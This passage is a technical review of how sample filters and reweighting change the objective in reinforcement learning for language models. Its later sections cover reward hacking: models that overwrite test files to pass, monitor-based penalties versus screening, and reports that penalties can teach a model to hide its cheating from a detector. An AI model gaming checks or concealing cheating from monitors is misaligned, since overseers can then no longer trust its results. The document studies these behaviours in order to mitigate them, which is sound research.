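### A comparison that controls for data volume

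Cui, Yang and Zhu (May 2026) tested a graded filter on prompts in *Learning-Zone Energy*. They generate eight responses to every prompt and give each group of responses a score with three factors: 4p(1 − p), where p is the group's success rate; the prompt's failure rate at the start of training; and a bonus if the prompt's success rate is rising. They then add random noise to the scores and keep the top 40% of groups. The noise they specify is large compared with the scores, so the filter is much gentler than a strict ranking. The best possible group is only about three times as likely to be picked first as a group with a score of zero.

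The experiment compared the filter with several alternatives by training two models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives average accuracy on three other mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| Random 40% of groups | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Top 40% by noisy score | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove prompts once their responses all agree | 29.4% | 42.5% |
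| Rejection fine-tuning | 33.0% | 34.8% |

The random control rules out the explanation that the model benefits simply from training on less data. It doesn't isolate the effect of changing the objective, because a random 40% includes many groups with no signal, while the scored 40% includes fewer. A control that randomly selects the same number of mixed groups would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of dropping groups with no signal. The poor result for removal fits the risk described above, since Cui and colleagues describe that baseline as permanent removal at first detection.

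The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and some of the tests are small. The smaller model's score on AMC 2023, another competition, rose from 57.5% to 65.0%, a difference of three problems. The gain over random selection at both model sizes is encouraging, but it could come from a better objective, a stronger signal, or both.

### Staleness filters that drop hard prompts

A filter can select on difficulty even if nobody designed it to. Asynchronous training generates responses and updates the policy at the same time, which avoids waiting for the slowest response. By the time a long response is ready, the policy may have been updated several times. Developers often discard the stalest responses because they come from an outdated policy. Hard problems tend to need longer responses, so this filter discards a larger share of their samples.

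Li, Ling and colleagues reported signs of this bias in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (September 2026). In a test with the policy held fixed, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have staler responses. In a separate training run, filtering by staleness gave a higher reward late in training than synchronous training, which has no stale data to filter. But the filtered run's validation accuracy was lower, averaging 39.2% against 41.1% over six mathematics benchmarks. The researchers suggest that an easier mix of training data may explain part of the higher reward.

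Filtering can raise the logged reward even when the policy has not improved. The average reward among kept prompts exceeds the average among all prompts by the covariance between a prompt's reward and its chance of being kept, divided by the average chance of being kept. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and the filter keeps 90% of the first half and 50% of the second. The logged success rate is then 59%, while the true rate is 50%.

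Li and colleagues' method, PACE, fully penalizes the time a response spent waiting after it was completed, but discounts the time spent generating it if the updated policy would still have found the text about as likely. PACE reached 41.3%, about two points above the simple staleness filter, while asynchronous training with no filter reached 36.3%. The simple filter therefore helped overall, even if it favored easy prompts. Both filters use the same rule for how much to discard, so the gap between them comes mainly from which responses they discard. PACE might do better because it keeps more hard prompts, or because it better identifies responses that no longer resemble the policy's own. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

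### Keeping equal numbers of right and wrong responses

Filters within a group can also reweight prompts. Suppose the code generates many responses to a prompt and keeps a subset in which a share c is right. Within each kind it chooses at random, and it then computes GRPO's advantages on the subset. The subset's mean reward is c and its standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)), so the average update has two parts:

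- Right responses make up a share c, have advantage (1 − c)/√(c(1 − c)), and have an average gradient of ∇ log p = ∇p/p.
- Wrong responses make up a share 1 − c, have advantage −c/√(c(1 − c)), and have an average gradient of ∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p/(1 − p).

Multiplying and adding gives

√(c(1 − c)) · [ 1/p + 1/(1 − p) ] · ∇p = √(c(1 − c)) · ∇ log( p/(1 − p) )

If the subset is representative, c = p and the result is GRPO's usual update for large groups. If the code always keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect samples, c = ½ and the update follows half the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Prompts with p = 0.1 or p = 0.9 then each get 2.8 times the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5, compared with 1.7 times under GRPO. The trade from the start of this section scores worse under the log-odds objective than under GRPO's, with a net change of −0.36, because the log-odds objective gives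 reliability on easy prompts as much weight as progress on hard ones.

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) use a filter of this kind in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. Generating many responses in parallel takes few resources per response, but updating the model on all of them can exceed the available memory. Their method, PODS, therefore generates a large group and trains on the subset whose rewards vary the most. They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring responses. With pass-or-fail rewards, half the responses in the subset are correct and half are incorrect whenever the group contains enough of both.

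When right answers are scarce, PODS keeps all of them and fills the rest of the subset with wrong ones, which limits the weight on very hard prompts. If the code generates 64 responses and keeps 16, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time (p = 0.01) gets a weight of about 13, while an even split of right and wrong answers would give it 51.

Xu and colleagues also found that keeping only the highest-scoring responses could make the model much worse, which they attribute to missing negative feedback. With pass-or-fail rewards, the damage could be so severe because the baseline is recomputed from the kept responses. If at least 16 of the 64 responses are right, the kept ones all have the same reward and the update is zero. The policy would therefore stop learning from any prompt it solved much more than a quarter of the time.

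In experiments on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, PODS reached GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. That speedup combines the effects of less compute per update, a larger pool of responses to choose from and the log-odds weighting, so we can't tell from it how much the new objective contributed.

### Sampling until both kinds appear

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates more responses to hard prompts instead of skipping them. In the balanced version, the policy keeps answering a prompt until it has enough right and enough wrong responses, up to a limit of 32. The code then trains on four of them, two right and two wrong where possible.

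They intend this to maximize the average of log p. Their final formula subtracts the success rate of the whole pool from each reward, then multiplies the update by 1/p to restore the logarithm's weighting. This would work if the four responses were a representative sample. With a balanced sample, the multiple of ∇p is

(1/p) · ½ · [ (1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p) ]

which is about 46 at p = 0.1, 2 at p = 0.5 and 5 at p = 0.9. The logarithm's weights are 10, 2 and 1.1. Their pseudocode omits the factor 1/p, and the update then follows half the log-odds minus p, which treats easy and hard prompts symmetrically. The method may be a good one, but neither version optimizes log p when both kinds of response are plentiful.

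With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the balanced version averaged 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks. GRPO scored 45.3% with groups of four, 46.1% with groups of eight and 47.3% with groups of 16. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the balanced version uses about as much compute for generation as GRPO with groups of eight to ten, although each training step took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four. On a harder training set, its 2.3-point lead over GRPO with groups of four grew to 3.6 points. These results are good evidence that extra sampling helps on hard prompts. But the extra samples include rare correct answers that GRPO misses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reweighting from that of exploration.

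They also argue that dynamic sampling biases training toward prompts of middling difficulty. This contradicts the earlier derivation, in which the filter multiplies every prompt's average contribution by the same factor. As evidence, they report that accuracy on easy prompts fell from 61.5% to 55.8% under DAPO but rose to 68.7% under GRPO. The drop may be real, but it is weak evidence of a general bias, because only 63 of the 5,000 prompts they examined counted as easy, and DAPO did slightly better than GRPO at the three harder levels. Their training recipe also includes a small entropy bonus, so the condition for the derivation doesn't strictly hold.

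### GRPO and rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts

The cleanest way to compare objectives is to keep the sampling procedure fixed and change only the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* comes close, since its method mainly changes the number the update is divided by. The gains on mazes and school mathematics therefore can't come from a larger sampling budget, though the new divisor also affects how noisy the updates are.

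Comparisons between whole training methods leave more explanations open. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran a careful one, published in October 2026, to test whether GRPO's advantage comes from the prompts it effectively selects. The task was to apply a sequence of operations to a range of integers and give a single number. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three random seeds per method, on three sets of prompts:

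- an easy set of 100 prompts;
- a mixed set of 100 prompts;
- a curated set, the 73 mixed prompts that the original model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

GRPO generated 19,200 responses over 300 steps. Rejection fine-tuning sampled 192 responses per prompt from the original model in a single round and trained on the correct ones. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations of rejection fine-tuning and only one of GRPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain why rejection fine-tuning did worse.

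| Training prompts | Rejection fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |

Chaudhry registered the first comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results. Those two match the number of generated responses as well as the prompts, so extra data can't explain the gap. Prompt selection doesn't explain it either. Rejection fine-tuning was 2.7 points less accurate with curated prompts than with the mixed set, though curation was expected to give it most of GRPO's advantage. Curation made no detectable difference for GRPO.

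Rejection fine-tuning usually favors hard prompts more than GRPO does, but this version did the opposite. It pooled the correct responses from all prompts, so each prompt's influence was proportional to how often the original model solved it. Apart from the removal of duplicates, the first update therefore followed the gradient of expected reward rather than its logarithm, because multiplying ∇ log p by p gives ∇p. In the mixed set, the 34 hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training responses. GRPO gives such prompts more weight, and 85% of its gain over the original model on that set came from hard test problems. Chaudhry suggests capping the number of responses per prompt, which would test how much of the gap is due to this weighting.

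Chaudhry also tested whether fresher samples would help by running three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each sampling from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the repeated version trained on more responses, and rerunning a test on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences at once, including learning from wrong answers, 300 refreshes of the policy instead of three, and a higher learning rate. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* had earlier found a gap of only four points when both methods sampled from the current policy throughout.

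Chaudhry's results also show little competition between tasks. The original model solved 92% of the easy test problems. Every version of both methods scored between 92% and 97% on them, including the GRPO runs that doubled accuracy on the hard problems.

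## Whether the change can be corrected

A developer can sometimes undo a filter's effect on the objective. If they know how likely each response was to pass, they can give the responses that passed extra weight to make up for similar ones the filter removed. The average update then follows the stated reward again. This works only if every response that matters has some chance of passing, and many common filters don't meet this condition.

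### Selection bias in wage data

Wage surveys record wages only for people who work, and people with better-paid options are more likely to work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that the resulting bias has the same form as the bias from omitting a relevant variable from a regression. Suppose each person's wage is a prediction plus an error U that averages zero in the population. Among people who work, the average wage is the prediction plus E[ U | works ]. An analyst who omits the second term will attribute its effect to other variables. In an example from Heckman's 1977 working paper, having children affects whether a woman works, so it can appear to lower wages even if it has no effect on them.

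Heckman points out that analysts cause the same bias when they choose the sample themselves, for instance by studying only families that stayed together. Reinforcement learning can combine the two causes, since the developer sets a length limit and the policy's behavior determines which responses exceed it. If selection is unrelated to U, it only reduces precision, as when a test machine crashes at random.

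When U and the variable that determines selection are jointly normal, the missing term is ρσλ, where ρ is their correlation, σ is the standard deviation of U, and λ grows as selection gets stricter. λ is about 0.8 when half of the sample passes and 2.1 when 5% does. By this formula, keeping the top half of responses on a score that has a 0.5 correlation with the reward raises the logged average reward by 0.4 standard deviations, even if the policy hasn't changed.

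Heckman's remedy estimates λ from a model of who gets selected and adds it to the regression. It needs some information about the people outside the sample, but not their wages. It also relies heavily on an assumption of normality, which pass-or-fail rewards don't satisfy. A developer, however, has the data that Heckman lacked, because the policy wrote the rejected responses and the checker usually scored them. The training code only has to use some of these responses.

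### Weighting each survivor

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others. Their estimate of a total is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the units in the sample

where yᵢ is the value of unit i and πᵢ is its chance of entering the sample. A unit enters with probability πᵢ and then counts as yᵢ/πᵢ, so on average it contributes exactly yᵢ.

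Policy A from the earlier example gives 30 correct, 30 wrong and 40 truncated responses in 100 attempts, for an average reward of 0.3. Suppose a filter keeps all the finished responses and a random quarter of the truncated ones. The 70 remaining responses have an average reward of 30/70, or 0.43. Giving each remaining truncated response a weight of four restores the average to 30/(60 + 40), or 0.3. The same method works for gradients, with yᵢ equal to a response's advantage times ∇ log π.

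Some training methods already make this correction. *ForkGRPO* (2026), which trains diffusion language models, computes advantages on the whole group and then trains on random subsets of the right and wrong responses. If a group has two right and 14 wrong responses and the method keeps two of each, the right ones get a weight of 1 and the wrong ones a weight of 7. The average update is then the same as with all 16. Without the weights, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong responses would change the objective to the log-odds, as in PODS. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) applies the same correction to a random subset of tokens.

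The correction requires the actual chance that a sample survives the filter, and an estimate based on a related quantity may not work. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studies tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Researchers often run these tests only on problems the model got right, which here raised the pass rate from 51% to about 58%. The paper estimated each problem's chance of a correct answer from its number of reasoning steps and weighted by the inverse. This removed only 23% of the gap, and a more flexible estimate removed 34%. The number of steps evidently didn't account for most of the link between correct answers and faithful reasoning.

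### Why a deterministic filter can't be undone

If a filter removes every truncated response, their inclusion probability πᵢ is zero and the formula has no truncated responses to weight. Aronow and Samii, in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, note that the total can't be estimated without bias when some units have no chance of inclusion.

If the checker gave truncated responses −1 instead of 0, policy A's average reward would fall from 0.3 to −0.1, but the 60 finished responses and their rewards would stay the same. Any formula that uses only those responses would give the same answer under both checkers, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. The proof of unbiasedness in *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes filters that deterministically remove responses by outcome.

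The developer can correct the change if they know that every rejected response has the same reward, c. Using c as the baseline gives rejected responses an advantage of zero, so removing them does not change the update, provided the code still divides by the number of responses generated, not the number kept. With c = 0, this is the plain policy gradient without a baseline, so updates are noisier. Dynamic sampling is harmless for a similar reason.

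The condition also applies to filters on prompts. If a filter keeps each group with a known probability, dividing each surviving group's contribution by that probability restores the original objective. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) analyzes one such case. A prompt that survives 36% of the time would need a weight of 2.8, but no weight can restore a prompt that the code has permanently deleted.

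### Keeping 10% of the rejected responses

A developer can meet the condition by keeping a random 10% of the responses that the filter would reject and giving each a weight of 10. For policy A, this keeps about four of the 40 truncated responses and weights them to count as 40. If the developer computes the baseline over all responses, the multiple of ∇P, which measures the push toward finishing, returns to its full value of 0.50. At ordinary weight, the same four responses would raise it only from 0.20 to 0.23.

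This correction adds noise. If a response would have contributed y, keeping it with probability s and weighting it by 1/s adds a variance of y²(1 − s)/s, which is 9y² when s is 10%. The table shows the effect for policy A's 100 attempts. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision, calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

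| Share of truncated responses kept | Weight of each | Estimated number truncated (actual number 40) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 40 ± 6 | 71 |
| 25% | 4 | 40 ± 11 | 45 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 ± 19 | 22 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 ± 63 | 2.5 |

A large batch makes this easier to tolerate. With 4,096 responses, the size of the Skywork batches, the estimate would typically be off by about 7% when each rejected response has a 10% chance of being kept. Individual groups would still be uneven, since a group with six truncated responses has a 53% chance of keeping none of them. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) derives a formula for tokens that, applied to responses, shows it takes 29 rejected responses to be 95% sure of keeping at least one. The paper also proves that 1/s is the only fixed weight that preserves every token's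 average contribution.

The remedy saves only the compute needed to update on the other 90% of responses, since the policy has already generated them. That saving may be worthwhile for truncated responses, which are the longest in the batch. If the update takes little compute, keeping every response is better.

Stopping responses early saves more computation but is harder to correct for. GRPO compares responses with each other, so an unfinished response is also missing from the baseline for the others. To handle this, Nomand and colleagues drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation and write the update as an average over pairs of responses. A pair is usable only if both responses finish, so its weight is one over the probability that both do. If the code continues each response independently with a probability of 10%, each usable pair has a weight of 100.

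Reweighting can fail even when every response has a nonzero chance of being kept, because that chance can be too small. In best-of-16, a median response is kept only if the other 15 all score lower, which happens about once in 32,768 groups. To correct for this, the response would need a weight of 32,768, and it would dominate any batch that contained it.

### Samples from an older policy

Weighting can also correct for responses that a different policy wrote. In asynchronous training, the code may update the current policy, π, using responses that an older version, μ, wrote. The correction takes four steps.

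1. Let g(y) be response y's contribution to the gradient, its advantage times ∇ log π.
2. The update should follow the average of g under the current policy, Σ π(y) · g(y).
3. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) turns this into Σ μ(y) · [ π(y)/μ(y) ] · g(y).
4. This is the average, over responses from the old policy, of g(y) times the ratio π(y)/μ(y).

The importance weight is the current policy's probability of writing a response divided by the old policy's. If the old policy wrote a response 2% of the time and the current one would write it 3% of the time, the weight is 1.5. The logic is the same as Horvitz and Thompson's, with the chance of writing a response in place of the chance of keeping it. The same condition applies, so the old policy must be able to write anything the current one can. Sampling settings that forbid unlikely tokens violate this condition.

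A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. Suppose each token's ratio is typically off by 2%, independently of the others. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is about 67% of the batch. At 10,000 tokens it is under 2%, so a batch of 4,096 responses has an effective size of about 75. Han and Hu warn that in long agent runs the weights can span several orders of magnitude, and a few responses then determine the whole update.

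Developers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios into one weight for the whole response. This makes the updates far less noisy, but it corrects only the choice of the next token, not the probability of the text before it. Han and Hu show that the two kinds of weight give unbiased gradients for different objectives, and that only whole-response weights target the original average reward.

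Limiting the age of the samples keeps the ratios closer to one. Gholipour and colleagues stress that this reduces noise but doesn't by itself remove the bias. They also describe VCPO, which lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. With VCPO, training was reportedly stable on samples up to 128 updates old.

### Two programs, one set of parameters

Ratios can differ from one even when the samples are fresh. Most developers generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training program. Both load the same parameters but do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently. The training program may therefore assign a token a slightly different probability from the one the inference engine used to sample it.

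The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which ones are chosen. The effect is usually tiny, but *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traced many collapsed responses to one or a few tokens. The sampler could give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it about 0.01. Elsewhere in the same response, the two probabilities typically differed by about 0.001.

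*INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that mismatch can crash a run after several days. Exact importance weights are the obvious correction, but they can be extremely noisy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the error of the update. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, this bound was over 20 times larger with exact weights than with no weights, because a few tokens had enormous ratios.

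Practitioners accept some bias to avoid this. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, and masked importance sampling sets it to zero if it falls outside certain limits. *INTELLECT-3* masks tokens whose ratios are too high or too low, while *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes training an agent model called ROME, masks only those whose ratios are too high. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that capping and masking sometimes only delayed a collapse, and proposes adjusting the learning rate instead.

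### Dropping large ratios is another filter

Suppose the code weights each response by w = π/μ and drops it if w exceeds a cutoff C. The average update is then

Σ μ(y) · w(y) · g(y) = Σ π(y) · g(y), with both sums over responses where w(y) ≤ C

The right-hand side is the ordinary update on fresh samples after a deterministic filter removes every response that the current policy produces more than C times as often as the old one did. These are the responses whose probability has grown by the largest factors, and their rewards can affect the update only through the baseline.

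For example, a policy might try a familiar method on a problem 90% of the time and a new method 10% of the time. After several updates it uses the new method 60% of the time, but training still uses responses from before those updates, so the new method's ratio is 6. Assume the familiar method earns 0.5 on average, the new one earns r, and the baseline is 0.5. Exact weights would then change the new method's probability in proportion to r − 0.5. A cutoff of 5 discards the new method's responses, so its probability doesn't change, whether the method always works or always fails. Computing the baseline from the whole batch, including the discarded responses, would restore only a tenth of the change.

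A cap of 5 does much less damage here because it gives responses that use the new method a weight of 5 instead of 6, which leaves 83% of the push. GRPO's usual clipping also keeps part of the signal. Once a token's probability has risen past the limit, clipping stops further increases but still lets the update lower it if the response did badly, whereas a mask on large ratios blocks both increases and decreases.

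This argument matters most for old samples, where a large ratio shows that the policy has changed. When the ratio comes from a numerical accident, dropping the token is like dropping a run from a crashed machine, provided that such accidents are mostly unrelated to what the policy writes. Yu and colleagues found that they are related. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and the trainer's odds for it are d times the other program's, the ratio is p + (1 − p)d. With d = 3, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.6 for one with p = 0.2. A fixed cutoff of 2 affects only the second token, even though the odds differ by the same factor for both, so fixed limits mostly remove signal where the model is unsure what to write next.

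Filtering whole responses can also select by length. *INTELLECT-3* drops a response if any token has a ratio below 0.00001. If one token in 100,000 fell below that limit, the rule would drop 1% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 48% of those with 65,536, the longest the run allowed. Similarly, a fixed limit on the product of a response's token ratios would treat long and short responses very differently. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains a model on physics olympiad problems, avoids this by using the geometric mean of the ratios instead. As with staleness filters, removing more of the long responses can remove more of the hard problems.

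### A comparison of exact, capped and masked weights

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, changing only how they handled the mismatch. They used three random seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop masks tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed range. CIS, their own method, uses a cap that gets tighter as the model becomes more confident in a token.

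| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Mask (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Confidence-dependent cap (CIS) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Exact ratios never gave the best result, although they are unbiased for the token-level objective. The mask beat them on all three models, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds, which was about 2.5 points for the fixed cap on Qwen1.5-MoE. Still, the results suggest that an update with some bias and little noise can train a better model than an unbiased one. On Qwen1.5-MoE, masking the ratio of the whole response scored 31.2% and capping it scored 32.3%, both worse than IcePop.

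Which tokens the correction changes seems to matter more than how many. CIS capped 3.8% of tokens. A fixed cap that affected a similar share, 4.3%, lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's average from 28.9% before training to 8.9%. A version of CIS that raised small weights was just as harmful, averaging 6.0%. That fits the anomaly in *LongCat-Next*. A token with a probability of 0.4 under the sampler and 0.01 under the trainer should have a weight of 0.025, and raising that weight trains the model heavily on a token it would rarely choose.

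### Three claims about a modified update

According to Gholipour and colleagues, researchers working on efficient training often conflate the three claims mentioned earlier. Speculative decoding can support the strongest of these, an exact guarantee for the intended objective. A draft model that needs less compute than the policy proposes tokens, and the exact form of the method accepts them in a way that leaves the policy's output distribution unchanged.

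A weaker claim is that the update is unbiased for a modified objective. One example is ESPO, which stops a response early when it seems to be failing and scores it as a failure. The update is unbiased for a task in which stopped responses count as failures, but 2.7% of them would have succeeded if the policy had finished them.

The weakest claim is that quality did not drop in the tests, and the comparison by Yu and colleagues supports only this. A control makes such a result more informative. ESPO scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, while stopping the same share of responses at random gave 42.4%, so ESPO's choice of which responses to stop does help.

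Gholipour and colleagues place importance-corrected old samples and filtering with known weights in the middle category, which seems too pessimistic for some of these methods. Keeping 10% of rejected samples and giving each a weight of 10 yields an unbiased estimate for the original objective, as does applying importance weights to whole responses. These two methods are worse than speculative decoding only because they add noise.

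| Method | What theory supports |
|---|---|
| Exact speculative decoding | Original objective, no added noise |
| Random 10% of rejects at weight 10 | Original objective, more noise |
| Whole-response importance weights | Original objective, often far more noise |
| Token-level importance weights | Modified objective |
| Early stopping scored as failure | Modified objective |
| Capped or masked weights | Less noise, with bias |

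### When the stated reward is faulty

All of these corrections are meant to recover the stated reward, which is the wrong goal when the developer is filtering because that reward is faulty. In the toy group of eight, response 3 replaced the checker's test function and earned full marks. If a detector flagged such responses for the code to drop, the 10% remedy would instead keep one in ten of them, with a weight of 10. Whenever response 3 was kept, its advantage of +1.29 would count as +12.9. On average, training would reinforce cheating exactly as much as it would without the filter.

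Importance weights cause the same problem with old samples. If cheating has become six times as common since the old policy generated a batch, each cheat in that batch gets a weight of about 6 and still has a positive advantage. A mask on large ratios would happen to help in this case because it would keep those samples from reinforcing cheating, but it would also prevent the reinforcement of an honest method that had spread as quickly.

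A developer can still use unbiased estimation after changing the reward. For instance, they could give flagged responses zero reward, the same as any other failure, and then keep a random tenth of them at weight 10. On average, the update would then discourage cheating by the intended amount. Restoring flagged responses at their original reward makes sense only if the detector is usually wrong. The same run may also filter out truncated responses, which should be restored at full weight if the developer wants the model to finish within the limit.

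## The view that filtering protects against reward hacking

Developers who screen for cheating change the objective on purpose, which helps only if the new objective is closer to the intended goal. The evidence is strongest for filtering before reinforcement learning starts, when developers remove cheating from the examples a model will imitate. During reinforcement learning, dropping samples that appear to cheat usually slows the growth of reward hacking, and penalizing them heavily enough can reverse it.

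### The case for dropping suspected cheats

Suppose a detector flags response 3, the cheat in the toy group of eight, and the code drops it before computing advantages. Two correct and five wrong responses remain. The correct ones each get an advantage of +1.58 instead of +1.29, and nothing in the update directly makes response 3 more probable. If the code instead keeps response 3 but penalizes it by lowering its reward to 0, its advantage becomes −0.58 and the update makes it less probable.

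Supporters of screening object that a penalty also trains the policy on the detector's output. For example, in the coding environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda built for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), a response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, and the standard penalty for a flagged response is 3. Suppose all 16 responses to a hard problem are honest and wrong, and the detector flags two of them by mistake. The other 14 then get an advantage of +0.38 each, and the two flagged ones get −2.65 each. This update can only teach the policy how to avoid being flagged. Under screening, the code drops the two flagged responses. The other 14 have equal rewards, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

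Filtering still puts some pressure on the policy to avoid being flagged, since a correct response is reinforced only if the filter keeps it. But this pressure is much weaker than it would be if the detector's verdict were part of the reward.

Baker and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues, found in 2025 that penalizing cheating visible in a model's written reasoning could fail to stop the cheating and teach the model to conceal it. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a severe case with a weak detector. Under a penalty from a simple text classifier, 46% of passing responses late in training were cheats, compared with 1.5% under the paper's own method. By then, the classifier gave a random cheat a higher suspicion score than a random honest response only 13% to 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

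### Removing cheats before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for filtering. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in two code files, one holding the problem and the other the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle. The researchers can still check the arithmetic exactly, so they know the true success rate.

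They collected about 16,000 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. The filter selected on the stated reward, so it kept every successful cheat. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the examples and trained them further with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat when they trained it with GRPO alone, but it cheated on 96% of problems when they fine-tuned it on these examples first.

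When the cheats were removed before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any condition tested.

The policy gradient explains why such a small change had such a large effect. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. If the policy cheats in a share q of its responses, the update changes that share at a rate proportional to q(1 − q). Cheating that appears once in 10,000 responses is therefore reinforced about a hundredth as strongly as cheating that appears once in 100. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any examples never learned to cheat.

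Partial filtering has a less certain effect. Another experiment held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. Hacking started later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. At 5%, one 3-billion-parameter model leveled off at about 19% hacking and a coding model of the same size at about 40%, while both reached 45% to 52% at higher shares. A third model reached about 80% at every share, so fewer cheats only delayed its hacking.

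This kind of filter has two advantages over one that runs during reinforcement learning. The examples come from a fixed collection, so the policy can't change which ones pass. Developers also need to check each example only once, which makes a resource-intensive, exact check more practical. Where no exact check exists, some cheats will remain.

Penalties during reinforcement learning also worked in this environment. The detector was perfect because cheating required editing a file in a way that a simple comparison would catch. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned a reward of 0.25, more than the 0 for a wrong answer, yet hacking fell below 20% and the true success rate kept improving. That makes sense if the policy can solve a problem honestly more than a quarter of the time, since an honest attempt then earns more reward on average than cheating.

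### An early comparison of screening and penalties

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published a benchmark that compared the two uses of a detector. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on programming problems with the test-overwriting loophole, using three random seeds per method. Without intervention, the trained model hacked on 79% of test problems. With a perfect detector, which had access to the correct labels, a penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%.

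The difference was larger with imperfect detectors. Most runs either avoided hacking or reached hacking rates between 40% and 60%. Across all detectors tested, four screened runs ended above 20%, compared with one penalized run. These counts are small, but they are some evidence that penalties work better than screening.

At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more programming problems than models trained with a penalty. When the detector flags an honest response by mistake, screening only wastes that response, while a penalty also teaches the policy to avoid whatever the response did.

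The researchers' 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, still reported optimistic results. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

### What happens when the detector misses a cheat

Hacking broke out in more screened runs because of the rewards in the coding environment. Suppose the detector misses 10% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and honest attempts pass 35% of the time, about the rate Wong and colleagues saw when hacking broke out. A successful hack earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution, unless the detector catches it.

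Under a penalty of 3, a hack keeps its reward of 3.5 one time in ten and otherwise gets 0.5, for an average of 0.8. Honest attempts average 1.55 before penalties and 1.25 once false alarms are included, so trying to solve the problem gets more reward on average than cheating.

The table shows a group of 16 responses, ten of which are hacks. The detector misses one hack and raises no false alarms. The table gives the advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation.

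| Responses | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|
| 9 caught hacks | −0.56 each | dropped |
| 1 missed hack | +2.44 | +1.71 |
| 2 correct honest attempts | +2.44 each | +1.71 each |
| 4 wrong honest attempts | −0.56 each | −1.29 each |
| **All hacks** | **−2.63** | **+1.71** |
| **All honest attempts** | **+2.63** | **−1.71** |

The missed hack earns an above-average reward under both methods. With a penalty, the nine caught hacks more than cancel its effect, so the group as a whole discourages hacking. With screening, the caught hacks have no effect and the missed hack is compared with honest attempts that mostly failed, so the same group encourages hacking.

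A toy policy that only chooses between cheating and trying honestly gives a general formula. Let k_h and k_o be the shares of hacks and honest attempts that the filter keeps, and let P be the overall acceptance rate. Apart from the factor q(1 − q), the push toward hacking is

(average reward for a hack − average reward for an honest attempt) · k_h · k_o / P

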